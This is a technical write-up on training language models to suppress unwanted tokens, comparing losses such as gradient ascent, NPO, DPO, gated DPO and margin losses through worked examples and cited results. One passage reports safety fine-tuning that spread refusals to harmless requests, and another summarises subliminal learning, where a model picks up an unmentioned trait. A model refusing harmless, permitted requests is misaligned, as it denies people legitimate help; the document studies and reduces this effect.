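The first two terms cannot be negative, so only the other tokens can lower the chosen token's probability, and each one's effect is proportional to its own probability. When the rejected token has a probability of 0.99, these other tokens have a combined probability of at most 0.01.

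Two names that fit the same slot in a story, such as "Elara" and "Nadia", plausibly have similar output embeddings. At the start of a run, this similarity shrinks the first term of the formula but cannot make it negative, so it is not a reason to expect the chosen name to fall.

When the chosen and rejected names have similar embeddings, suppression probably disrupts the rest of the vocabulary more, even though the chosen name itself rises. To widen the gap between their logits by $m$ through the hidden state alone, training must move the hidden state by at least $m / \|W_c - W_r\|$. For a change of 9.6 logits, that is at least 9.6 units if the embeddings are one unit apart, and 19.2 if they are half a unit apart. A longer movement can change the logits of unrelated tokens more.

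The protection also wears off once the rejected token is rare and a chosen token dominates, because the position then resembles the starting point of the one-token tests. A loss that keeps pushing from there could lower the chosen token's probability again.

CHES does not help select final-token pairs, because every pair scores zero. Both tokens in a pair follow the same text, so each sum contains the same single hidden state. CHES may be more useful for pairs of whole passages, such as Chen and colleagues' memorised texts and their paraphrases.

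### Spillover between training examples

Razin and colleagues also derive how one single-token pair affects the chosen token of another. The same derivation covers any token $w$ at any prompt $x'$, including prompts outside the training set. A step on prompt $x$, with chosen token $c$ and rejected token $r$, changes the log-probability of $w$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_{x'}, h_x\rangle \Big( \mathbb{1}[w = c] - \mathbb{1}[w = r] + \pi(r \mid x') - \pi(c \mid x') \Big)$$

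The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The formula counts only the influence that passes through the output embeddings. It leaves out the influence that passes through the layers below, which prompts also share.

Suppose that at one position "Elara" has a probability of 0.90, "Nadia" has 0.03 and "Freya" has 0.02, and "Nadia" is the chosen token. If another example rejects "Elara" in favour of "Freya", the bracket is 0.88 and the probability of "Nadia" rises, so the two examples help each other. If the other example instead rejects "Nadia" in favour of "Freya", the bracket is −0.99 and the probability of "Nadia" falls. A developer who suppresses many names should therefore avoid offering one unwanted name as the alternative to another.

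The formula also indicates why common words are risky targets. The token " the" most often opens the loops Liquid AI described. In an ordinary sentence where " the" has a probability of 0.60 and the training example's alternative has 0.05, the bracket is −0.45, so a step against a loop also makes " the" less probable in that sentence if the two hidden states have a positive inner product. The inner product is probably positive in most cases. In Llama-3-8B, Razin and colleagues found positive inner products for over 99% of the hidden states they compared across paired responses, although both responses in each pair answered the same prompt.

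Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured an approximate version of the full kernel while fine-tuning models to refuse harmful requests. They compared these requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a python process". The kernel between the two groups was high and stayed fairly stable during training, which supports Ren and Sutherland's assumption. Refusals accordingly spread to the harmless requests, and after training, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 34% of those in one benchmark.

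Lu and colleagues then added a preliminary stage that pushed the hidden representations of the two kinds of request apart. This lowered the kernel between them, and after the same safety training the model answered 71% of the harmless requests. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell only from 95% to 94%. When harmless examples were added to the safety training without this stage, the model answered only 53% of the harmless requests, so the extra examples don't account for the whole improvement.

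The separation lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of science questions from 56% to 51%. The experiment trained models to produce a response rather than suppress one, but it is still the most direct evidence here that lowering the kernel reduces spillover.

Preference training also changes the probability of text outside the dataset. Ren and Sutherland found that during DPO, paraphrases of the rejected responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of the preferred ones, although the training data contained neither. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answer to one question also made that answer more probable in reply to a different question.

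*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares one training step on a single pair with one step on many pairs. After the step on a single pair, the preferred response and a response with a similar meaning both became more likely. After the step on many pairs, many of the preferred responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to updates from related responses interfering with each other. Because the comparison covers only one step, it doesn't show how the interference builds up over a training run.

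The change can grow large if many examples push the hidden states in a common direction. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses, using the average log-probability per token as the score. The model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost all the text it generated degenerated into repetitions of the fragment "textt". The hidden states had shifted by nearly the same vector at every position and in every prompt, for both good and bad responses. In the collapsing runs they examined, this shift lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by no more than 2.7 in an average list. The ranking loss depends only on this difference, so it did little to limit the shift.

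Li and colleagues then added the learned shift to an untrained copy of the model and reproduced the collapse, whereas random shifts of the same length did not, which is good evidence that the learned shift was the cause. Similar collapses occurred in 14 of the 17 base models they tried. Standard DPO also produced a shared shift but no collapse, so the result does not extend to every preference loss.

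They did not test final-token pairs. Both tokens in such a pair use the same hidden state, and the loss at that position depends only on that state's component along $W_c - W_r$, so movement perpendicular to that direction doesn't change the loss. A dataset that rejects the same few tokens thousands of times also pushes the hidden states away from those tokens' embeddings, which makes a shared shift plausible in suppression too.

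Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it, has found a similar pattern. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which fine-tuning raised the probability of one word. Tokens with output embeddings similar to that word's tended to have larger logit increases, with a rank correlation of 0.44. A shift of the hidden state in a single direction explained 99.5% of the variation in how much the logits rose. The correlation is too weak to predict which individual words will change, and *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) warns that similar embeddings do not establish a causal link between two words.

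Leaving a word out of the loss does not fully protect it from change. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a small student model that learned from a teacher with a preference for bears. When the researchers removed all the single-token spellings of ten animals from the loss, the student picked up drastically less of the preference, but still more than the baseline.

The formatting around a prompt can also carry the influence. Chat models wrap every message in the same template tokens, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that a LoRA adapter active only at those tokens reproduced the subliminal effect. The effect disappeared when the adapter was active everywhere except at those tokens. The effect was also noisy and changed markedly with small changes in context. If suppression spreads the same way, a test could miss it by using prompts formatted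 differently from the training examples.

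## Losses that keep pushing, and weights that make the push fade

Suppression training is useful while the rejected token is still probable. Once the token is rare, further training hardly changes what the model writes, but it keeps changing weights that are used for every other prompt. Much of the damage therefore depends on how strongly the loss pushes down a token that is already rare.

The table compares several losses on one rejected token at one position, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Each figure is how far a gradient step with $\eta = 1$ lowers the token's logit. Gradient ascent minimises $\log p$, as in the four-token example, and unlikelihood training minimises $-\log(1-p)$. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own text and training penalises the bad samples. The model samples the token with probability $p$, and the push is then $1-p$, so the average push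 is $p(1-p)$. The two rows for NPO, the rejected-only variant of DPO, assume the reference model gave the token a probability of 0.9.

| Loss | Push on the rejected logit | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $1-p$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | $W(1-p)$ | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| NPO, $\beta = 1$ | $W(1-p)$ | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
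| Penalising the model's own samples | $p(1-p)$ on average | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Unlikelihood training | $p$ | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

At a probability of 0.001, gradient ascent pushes about a thousand times as hard as unlikelihood training.

On a single example, though, all these losses move the model along the same path. Each depends only on the rejected token's probability, so their gradients point in the same direction, in both the weights and the logits, and differ only in length. A fading push therefore can't redirect the freed probability to better alternatives. It slows training late in the path, where the runner-up takes probability from all the other tokens. In a large training set, it also leaves a larger share of each update for rejected tokens that the model still ranks first.

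The four-token example shows the difference in speed. Both rows below start from probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 and show the result of 14 steps against A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0002 | 0.980 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.050 | 0.764 | 0.126 | 0.060 |

With unlikelihood training, B overtakes A at the third step instead of the ninth, because the push is strongest at the start. The push then weakens so much that A would take well over 2,000 more steps to reach 0.0002. If A did reach 0.0002, the damage to C and D would be as bad as it is after gradient ascent.

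### Gradient ascent's collapse in unlearning

Researchers first used gradient ascent for unlearning because it looks like training in reverse. The usual test is TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. A model learns all 200 and must then forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

*Negative Preference Optimization* tracked this process step by step on Llama-2-7b-chat. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth gradient step, when the model most closely resembled one that had never seen those authors. The model then collapsed, as mentioned earlier, and its general utility fell to zero. Adding ordinary training on the authors to be kept (a retain loss) did not prevent the decline. Stopping at the right moment is hard because the paper found that this moment varies from case to case with no discernible pattern.

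The paper attributes the damage to the push of $1-p$, which stays close to one on a rare token, so every step moves the model by about the same amount. It proves that, in logistic regression, the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

The proof assumes that there are no more examples than features and that different examples barely overlap. Language model prompts overlap a great deal, so the theorem describes how far the model moves on the targeted examples but not how much of that movement carries over to other text. Evidence linking distance to damage has to come from the experiments, where divergence from the original model exploded under gradient ascent but grew slowly and levelled off under NPO.

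### Unlikelihood training

The loss $-\log(1-p)$ predates this work on unlearning, and its original purpose was close to suppression. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) used it to try to stop language models from repeating themselves. In greedy continuations from their ordinary model, 43% of the word sequences they counted were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their rejected tokens were all the words already in the passage, except the correct next word.

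They added the penalty, with a weight $\alpha$, to ordinary training on the correct next token. With $\alpha = 1$, the logits of tokens other than the correct and rejected ones rise when the rejected token's probability is above 0.5 and fall when it is below. Once the rejected token no longer dominates, the loss therefore behaves more like ordinary language modelling.

A second version let the model write a continuation and penalised tokens that belonged to repeated sequences. It substantially reduced repetition in under 1,500 updates. Welleck and colleagues report that perplexity stayed about the same with both versions. This is encouraging, but their model was a 16-layer network that had few abilities besides continuing text, so there was little else for such training to damage.

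The "unlikelihood" baseline in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test degenerated, but this is not evidence against $-\log(1-p)$, because the baseline used a different loss despite its name. It lowered the log-probability of rejected responses directly, so its push on a rare token is the one in the gradient-ascent row of the table.

Unlikelihood training has its own weakness for suppression because its push depends on the token's absolute probability, not its rank. Suppose a stock name has a probability of 0.10 and the next most likely tokens have 0.02 each. Greedy decoding still picks the stock name every time, but the push has already dropped to 0.10.

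### How slowly NPO fades for a single token

NPO starts from the DPO loss and drops the preferred response. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, this leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

To see how hard this pushes, write $u$ for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The loss is then $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + e^u)$, and its derivative with respect to $\log \pi_\theta$ is

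$$W = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\beta\cdot\frac{e^u}{1+e^u} = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

The NPO gradient is therefore the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $W$. This weight is one at the start, when the two models agree, and approaches zero as the response becomes much less probable than it was. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays at one and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

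For a single token at $\beta = 0.1$, the usual DPO default, the weight barely fades. If the token falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the ratio of probabilities is 1 to 900. Raised to the power 0.1, that ratio is still 0.51, so

$$W = \frac{2 \times 0.51}{0.51 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

The token has practically disappeared from the output, and the push is still two-thirds as strong as that of gradient ascent.

The push fades much sooner for whole sequences because a sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 50 tokens loses half its probability, the sequence becomes $2^{50}$ times less probable and $W$ drops to 0.06. A single token that loses half its probability still has a weight of 0.97. To bring that weight down to 0.06, training would have to lower the token's probability from 0.9 to about $8 \times 10^{-16}$. A value of $\beta$ that works for whole answers therefore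 leaves a single-token method close to gradient ascent. Raising $\beta$ to 1 restores the fading, as the table shows.

Even a slow fade makes a large difference over a long run. Suppose that each full-strength step lowers the log-probability by one unit. After 100 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 100 and NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ by about 29. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 1,000 and NPO by about 53.

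On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method tested that forgot 10% of the authors to a meaningful degree and kept most of the model's utility. It also worked for forgetting 50% and 90% of them, but only with retain-loss weights of 5 and 12. So the fading weight wasn't the only thing preserving utility, and in these larger cases the retain loss preserved much of it.

### DPO's coefficient

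On a final-token pair, the size of DPO's equal and opposite pushes is the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap, with its sign reversed:

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The factor $\beta$ is constant, so the push fades only through the $\sigma$ term, which starts at 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, this term is still 0.12 after the gap has widened by 20 logits.

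In the tapestry example, a change of 20 logits would turn odds of 1,980 to 1 in favour of "Tapestry" into odds of about 245,000 to 1 against it, and DPO would still be pushing with almost a quarter of its starting strength. The suppression has already worked once the gap has widened by 9.6 logits, because "Mural" then leads by 2, but the term is still 0.28, more than half its starting value.

A larger $\beta$ makes the push fade earlier. With $\beta = 0.5$, the term is 0.008 after a change of 9.6 logits. The larger $\beta$ also makes the push five times as strong at the start.

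In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, which studies models that read images as well as text, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) also argue that the fading built into DPO is too weak. They describe a wide "vulnerable region" in which the rejected response is already improbable but the push is still strong enough to cause squeezing. They place it at $\sigma$ terms of roughly 0.2 to 0.01, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means the gap has widened by 14 to 46 log units.

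Measurements from real training runs are consistent with this. Mouiche and Bahi averaged DPO's coefficient over held-out pairs and found that it fell by only 43.5% after 4,500 training examples on Pythia-410M. It fell by 3.7% on LLaMA-7B, but DPO also caused much less squeezing in that model.

The optimiser complicates all these figures. The NPO experiments on TOFU used AdamW, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. *Negative Preference Optimization* notes that this makes AdamW insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. If the push faded slowly and equally on every example, AdamW would probably undo much of the fading. Fading weights should help most when the push fades on some examples before others, or when another term, such as a retain loss, keeps its full strength.

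### Gating the rejected response

Since DPO's fading is so slow, a developer can add a weight that depends directly on how unlikely the rejected response has become. Mouiche and Bahi call their version Gate-DPO. They multiply the rejected response's term by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - g\,h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(s - \tau)\big)$$

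$h$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss. The statistic $s$ measures how probable the rejected response is now, $\tau$ is the threshold at which the gate is half closed, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it closes. Training treats $g$ as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the gate.

They tried two statistics. The sequence version uses the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, with a threshold of 0.10. The token version uses the 10th percentile of those probabilities, with a threshold of 0.005, to catch responses in which only a few tokens' probabilities have collapsed. Both produce a single gate for the whole response. With $\alpha = 50$, the sequence gate can fall as low as 0.7%, but the token gate never falls below 44% because its threshold is so close to zero.

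The gate also indirectly prolongs the upward push on the preferred response. It slows the growth of the difference inside $\sigma$, which keeps the coefficient shared by both responses larger for longer.

The table shows the average change in log-probability from the model before DPO, after training Pythia-410M on about 5,000 preference pairs. IPO is a loss with a fixed target for the gap. Cal-DPO adds terms that pull each response towards its own target, and DPO-Shift scales down the rejected term on the same schedule for every pair.

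| Method | Gap | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token | +8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

IPO is a fairer comparison for Gate-DPO than plain DPO, which widened the gap much further and may have done some of its damage as a result. IPO and the sequence gate reached the same gap of 8.48, yet unrelated responses lost 7.82 log units under IPO and 1.42 under the gate. So two runs can separate the pair equally well and do very different amounts of harm to other responses. DPO-Shift barely improved on DPO, which suggests that it matters which pairs the weakening applies to.

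The exact figures deserve caution. In a separate threshold sweep on the same model, with the same stated training budget, plain DPO lowered preferred responses by 4.84 instead of 11.90. The "unrelated" category also includes scrambled text, and making scrambled text less likely does no harm.

The experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the size of the problem varied by model. On the same preference data, DPO lowered preferred responses by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, so the gate had little to correct in LLaMA-7B. With the gate, preferred responses became more probable in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

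Mouiche and Bahi's evidence on output quality is thin. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 prompts and preferred the gated models' answers between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time. Both the gated and DPO models had so little training that they often fell into loops. Asked how the sea looks from the beach, the DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. It still won, because the judge had to pick the answer closer in meaning to a reference and the gated model had started to explain how to build a 3D model of the sea.

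Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a nearly identical gate, based on the average log-probability of the rejected response's tokens, and tested it on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On MMMU, a broad test of questions about images, their method scored 74.6, against 71.1 for DPO and 70.2 for the original model. The method also began with a gentler stage of fine-tuning, so the gate accounts for only part of the gain, though they report it was the main cause. They measured task performance but not the effect on unrelated text.

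Neither paper tried a gate on final-token pairs. The sequence gate would at least close at a sensible point there, because $s$ is the rejected token's probability. The gate would be almost fully open when that probability is 0.15, half closed at 0.10 and nearly shut at 0.001.

But a gate would also break the cancellation that leaves all other logits unchanged under plain DPO. Each of those logits would instead fall by an amount proportional to $(1-g)\,p_j$. Once the gate has shut, the loss is ordinary training on the chosen token, which takes probability from every alternative. A method for single tokens would need to weaken the upward push on the chosen token and the downward push on the rejected token together.

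### Weighting tokens within a response

NPO and DPO compute one coefficient for a whole response and apply it to every token, including words like "the" that nobody wants to suppress. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, show that the quantity inside the DPO loss is a sum over tokens:

$$h(y_w) - h(y_l) = \sum_i \omega_i\,q_i^{w} - \sum_j \omega_j\,q_j^{l}$$

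Here $q$ is the log-ratio for one token and $\omega$ is its weight, which is one for every token in plain DPO. Their method gives more weight to tokens with similar counterparts in the other response, because they expect shared content to be the most likely to answer the question. Suppression needs more weight on tokens without such counterparts, since the unwanted phrase is what the two responses don't share. A final-token pair is the extreme case, with all the weight on one position.

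Another scheme they list divides every weight by the response's length. Applied to NPO, this would stop the push from fading faster for long sequences. The 50 tokens that each lost half their probability would have a weight of 0.97 again instead of 0.06, and the developer would have to raise $\beta$ to compensate.

Applying the loss only to the tokens that carry the unwanted facts can still badly damage the model. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, ran NPO on the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors, and the model's utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When they had ChatGPT-4 pick out the words that carried the private facts and applied NPO to those alone, utility still fell by 74%. The other words in the same answers also became less probable, even though the loss no longer included them.

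This fits with the spread through shared weights. The arithmetic of $W$ also suggests another cause, which Zhou and colleagues don't discuss. NPO's weight fades later when the product has fewer tokens, so each targeted word may have been pushed for longer.

Zhou and colleagues made two changes in response. They added ordinary training on the general words, which slowed the decline in utility considerably. They also replaced the probability in NPO with the raw logit of the unwanted token. Lowering a probability raises the logits of the alternatives, whereas a loss on one raw logit doesn't directly push the others. With both changes, the model kept most of its utility and forgot roughly as well as it did with NPO. However, a model can satisfy the raw-logit loss by lowering all its logits together, which leaves every probability unchanged.

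### Penalising mistakes in reinforcement learning

The best evidence that pushing probabilities down need not narrow a model's output comes from reinforcement learning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. They trained one version of each model only on its wrong answers and another only on its correct ones. They then measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. At large $k$, a model needs varied answers to score well.

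The model trained only on wrong answers matched or beat the original model at every $k$ up to 256. The entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's predictions on held-out problems, a measure of how spread out the predictions are, stayed close to its original level. Training only on correct answers made the entropy drop quickly, and beyond $k = 8$ the model did worse than before training.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by the average push of $p(1-p)$ and by the freed probability going to alternatives that are already likely under the model. That can't be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent redistributes the freed probability by the same rule. The source of the rejected tokens also matters. Suppose that the four-token model samples freely and training penalises every token it samples. A is sampled 90% of the time, and its logit falls by 0.10 each time. One of the other three is sampled the remaining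 10% of the time, and A's logit then rises by 0.90. These changes cancel exactly on average, as do those for B, C and D. A token's logit falls on average only if the token leads to wrong answers more often than its alternatives do.

A suppression dataset has no such balance, because its examples list only the unwanted token, never the alternatives. It also keeps those examples after the model has stopped producing the token, whereas training on the model's own samples stops penalising a mistake once the model stops making it. The result is therefore little evidence that training on a fixed list of rejected tokens is safe. It suggests that a developer should generate fresh examples during the run and drop those whose rejected token the model no longer produces.

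*SPS* nevertheless reports squeezing in reinforcement learning. It used GRPO, a common algorithm that learns from right and wrong answers together, and measured Pass@128 on five sets of olympiad problems. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 40.0 to between 36.0 and 37.3, depending on training set size, while that of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34.7 to between 47.3 and 50.7. *SPS* hypothesizes that the smaller model started with a more peaked distribution, which made the squeezing worse.

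The decline is small. Scores on these benchmarks move in steps of 3.33 points, which implies that each has 30 problems, so the smaller model lost four to six problems out of 150. GRPO also rewards correct answers, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments it was the rewards that reduced variety. The arithmetic of squeezing applies whenever training penalises a rare token that the model sampled, but we can't use the GRPO results to separate that effect from the effect of the rewards.

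## Margin losses that stop once an alternative is ahead

A fading weight depends on how unlikely the rejected token has become. But suppression succeeds at a position once a chosen token is safely ahead of the rejected one, so a loss can instead depend on the gap between the two tokens and stop widening it once it reaches a set margin.

In the four-token example, B starts 2.9 logits behind A. A margin of 2 would stop training once B led A by 2 logits. Greedy decoding would then no longer pick A, but sampling at temperature 1 would still pick it about once for every seven times it picked B, because B would be $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit difference, so sampling would pick A about once for every 55 times it picked B.

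"Margin" has several meanings in this literature. In some losses, it is a threshold past which an example contributes nothing. In others, it is an extra amount of separation that makes the loss push harder but never makes it stop. It can also mean the gap itself, as when Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning library, describes DPO as widening the margin between two completions.

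### Where each loss stops

The hinge loss has a true stopping point. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), a method from about the same time as DPO, applies it to the log-probabilities of two responses. On a final-token pair, it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; m - \Delta), \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta < m \\ 0 & \text{if } \Delta > m \end{cases}$$

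where $m$ is the margin. The expression on the right is the push, meaning how far a step with $\eta = 1$ raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one. It stays at full strength up to the margin and then vanishes.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a squared distance from a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = 2\Big(\frac{1}{2\tau} - (\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

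IPO's push on a pair shrinks steadily as the gap approaches the target and reverses if the gap overshoots it. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) summarises the reason for this design: when one response always wins, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap goes to infinity, and the intended limit on drift from the reference model loses its effect. Suppression data fits this case closely because the stock name is the rejected token whenever it appears.

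SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

With single tokens, both lengths are one, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - \gamma)$ and the push is $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$. The margin $\gamma$ is the kind that increases separation. Raising it makes the push stronger at every gap, and the push never reaches zero.

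The table compares the push at several gaps in the four-token example, where $\Delta$ starts at −2.9. Each margin loss has a target lead of 2, which for SimPO means $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$. DPO uses $\beta = 0.1$ and has no target.

| Loss | $\Delta = -2.9$ | $\Delta = 0$ | $\Delta = 1.9$ | $\Delta = 2.1$ | $\Delta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | 9.8 | 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −6 |
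| SimPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.031 |

A developer can rescale any row by changing the learning rate, so only the relative change along each row matters. As the gap grows from −2.9 to 5, DPO's push falls by less than 40%. SimPO's falls by about 95%, which in practice is close to stopping, though the remaining push still adds up over a long run.

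### Absolute and relative margins

The starting point of the measurement also matters. SLiC's hinge and SimPO measure the gap itself. IPO measures how far the gap has widened since the start of training, and so does the hinge loss that Hugging Face's *Training customization*, a guide to modifying the library's trainers, gives as sample code. On a final-token pair, that code computes

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - \beta\,(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

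The loss reaches zero once the gap has widened by $1/\beta$. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a reference page for the same library, describes $\beta$ as the reciprocal of the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap for every pair must widen by 10 logits before the loss reaches zero, whatever the gap was at the start.

A relative margin works badly for suppression because it widens the gap by the same amount regardless of where the gap started. After 10 logits of widening, B would lead A by 7.1 logits and be about 1,200 times as likely. In the tapestry example, where the rejected token started 7.6 logits ahead, the same widening would leave "Mural" ahead by only 2.4. A rejected token that started 12 logits ahead would still be the model's top choice when the loss stopped. With an absolute margin, training widens the gap at each position only as far as necessary.

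### The inverted hinge loss

The inverted hinge loss, which Cha and colleagues proposed for unlearning in 2024, needs no list of chosen tokens. It compares the unwanted token with whichever other token is currently the most probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p_r - \max_{v \neq r} p_v$$

Writing $s$ for that strongest rival, a gradient step changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,p_r(1 - p_r + p_s), \qquad \Delta z_s = +\eta\,p_s(1 - p_s + p_r), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\,p_j(p_r - p_s)$$

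where $j$ is any other token. In the four-token example, A's logit falls by 0.135 at the first step and B's rises by 0.093. The logits of C and D rise by about 0.02 each.

Despite its name, the loss does not stop at any particular lead. It reaches its minimum of zero only when the rival token has all the probability. The push on the rejected token fades as that token becomes rare, much as in unlikelihood training, while the push on the rival continues. Suppose the probability of the rejected token A has fallen to 0.044 and that of its rival B has risen to 0.778, with C at 0.121 and D at 0.056. The next step lowers A's logit by 0.08 and raises B's by 0.21, and it now also lowers C's by 0.09 and D's by 0.04.

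That may be acceptable in unlearning, where any fluent answer without the forgotten fact will do. In suppression, this loss would make the runner-up nearly certain, even if it is another stock name. A developer who wants variety has to choose the alternatives and limit how much each one's probability rises.

### FTPO's preference term

FTPO allows several chosen tokens at once. Paech and colleagues define the gap $\Delta_c$ between each chosen token $c$ and the rejected token, and combine the gaps as

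$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c\,\mathrm{softplus}(m - \Delta_c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \mathrm{clamp}\Big(\frac{m - \Delta_c}{m},\, 0,\, 1\Big)$$

Softplus is $\log(1 + e^x)$, a smooth version of the hinge. The clamp replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. A chosen token that is still behind the rejected one therefore has a weight of one, a token halfway to the margin has 0.5, and a token past the margin has zero. The default margin is 2. (The paper's main text also divides $m - \Delta_c$ by a temperature, which its appendix leaves out. The calculations here set it to one.)

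Since $-\log\sigma(x)$ equals $\mathrm{softplus}(-x)$, the softplus part is SimPO's loss on a single-token pair with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = m$. FTPO adds the weight that switches the loss off. The same $m$ sets how hard the loss pushes, through the softplus, and where it stops, through the clamp.

This makes it hard to test the stop on its own by raising $m$. Paech and colleagues tried a margin of 16, which they describe as effectively disabling the stop, and the model collapsed. But a margin of 16 also raises the target, so that the chosen token must be about 8.9 million times as likely as the rejected one. At a gap of 10, the push with $m = 16$ is still 0.998, whereas it would have been 0.0003 if they had removed the clamp and kept $m = 2$ in the softplus. The collapse is good evidence against a huge target, but weaker evidence that a loss with a modest target needs a hard stop.

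With the weights treated as constants, a step raises the logit of each chosen token by

$$\Delta z_c = \eta\,\frac{w_c\,\sigma(m - \Delta_c)}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}}$$

and lowers the rejected token's logit by the sum of these amounts. The table shows the four-token example after training has stopped, with $\eta = 1$ and the default margin. In one run B is the only chosen token, and in the other B, C and D all are.

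| | A | B | C | D | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 | |
| B chosen | 0.074 | 0.866 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 3 |
| B, C and D chosen | 0.027 | 0.376 | 0.314 | 0.283 | 5 |

Training with one chosen token replaces a dominant A with a dominant B, while training with three produces variety. Liquid AI gives this as the reason for using a group of alternatives, up to 20 in its own training sets. The weights help by favouring the alternatives that are furthest behind. After three steps of the longer run, B, C and D lead A by 0.98, 0.48 and 0.09 respectively, and the next step raises D's logit by 0.37 but B's by only 0.17.

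The margin is a ratio, so its effect on the rejected token's probability depends on how many chosen tokens there are. If a single chosen token is 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one, the rejected token can have up to 12% of the probability. With four chosen tokens, each that likely, the rejected token can have at most 3.3%, and with twenty, at most 0.7%.

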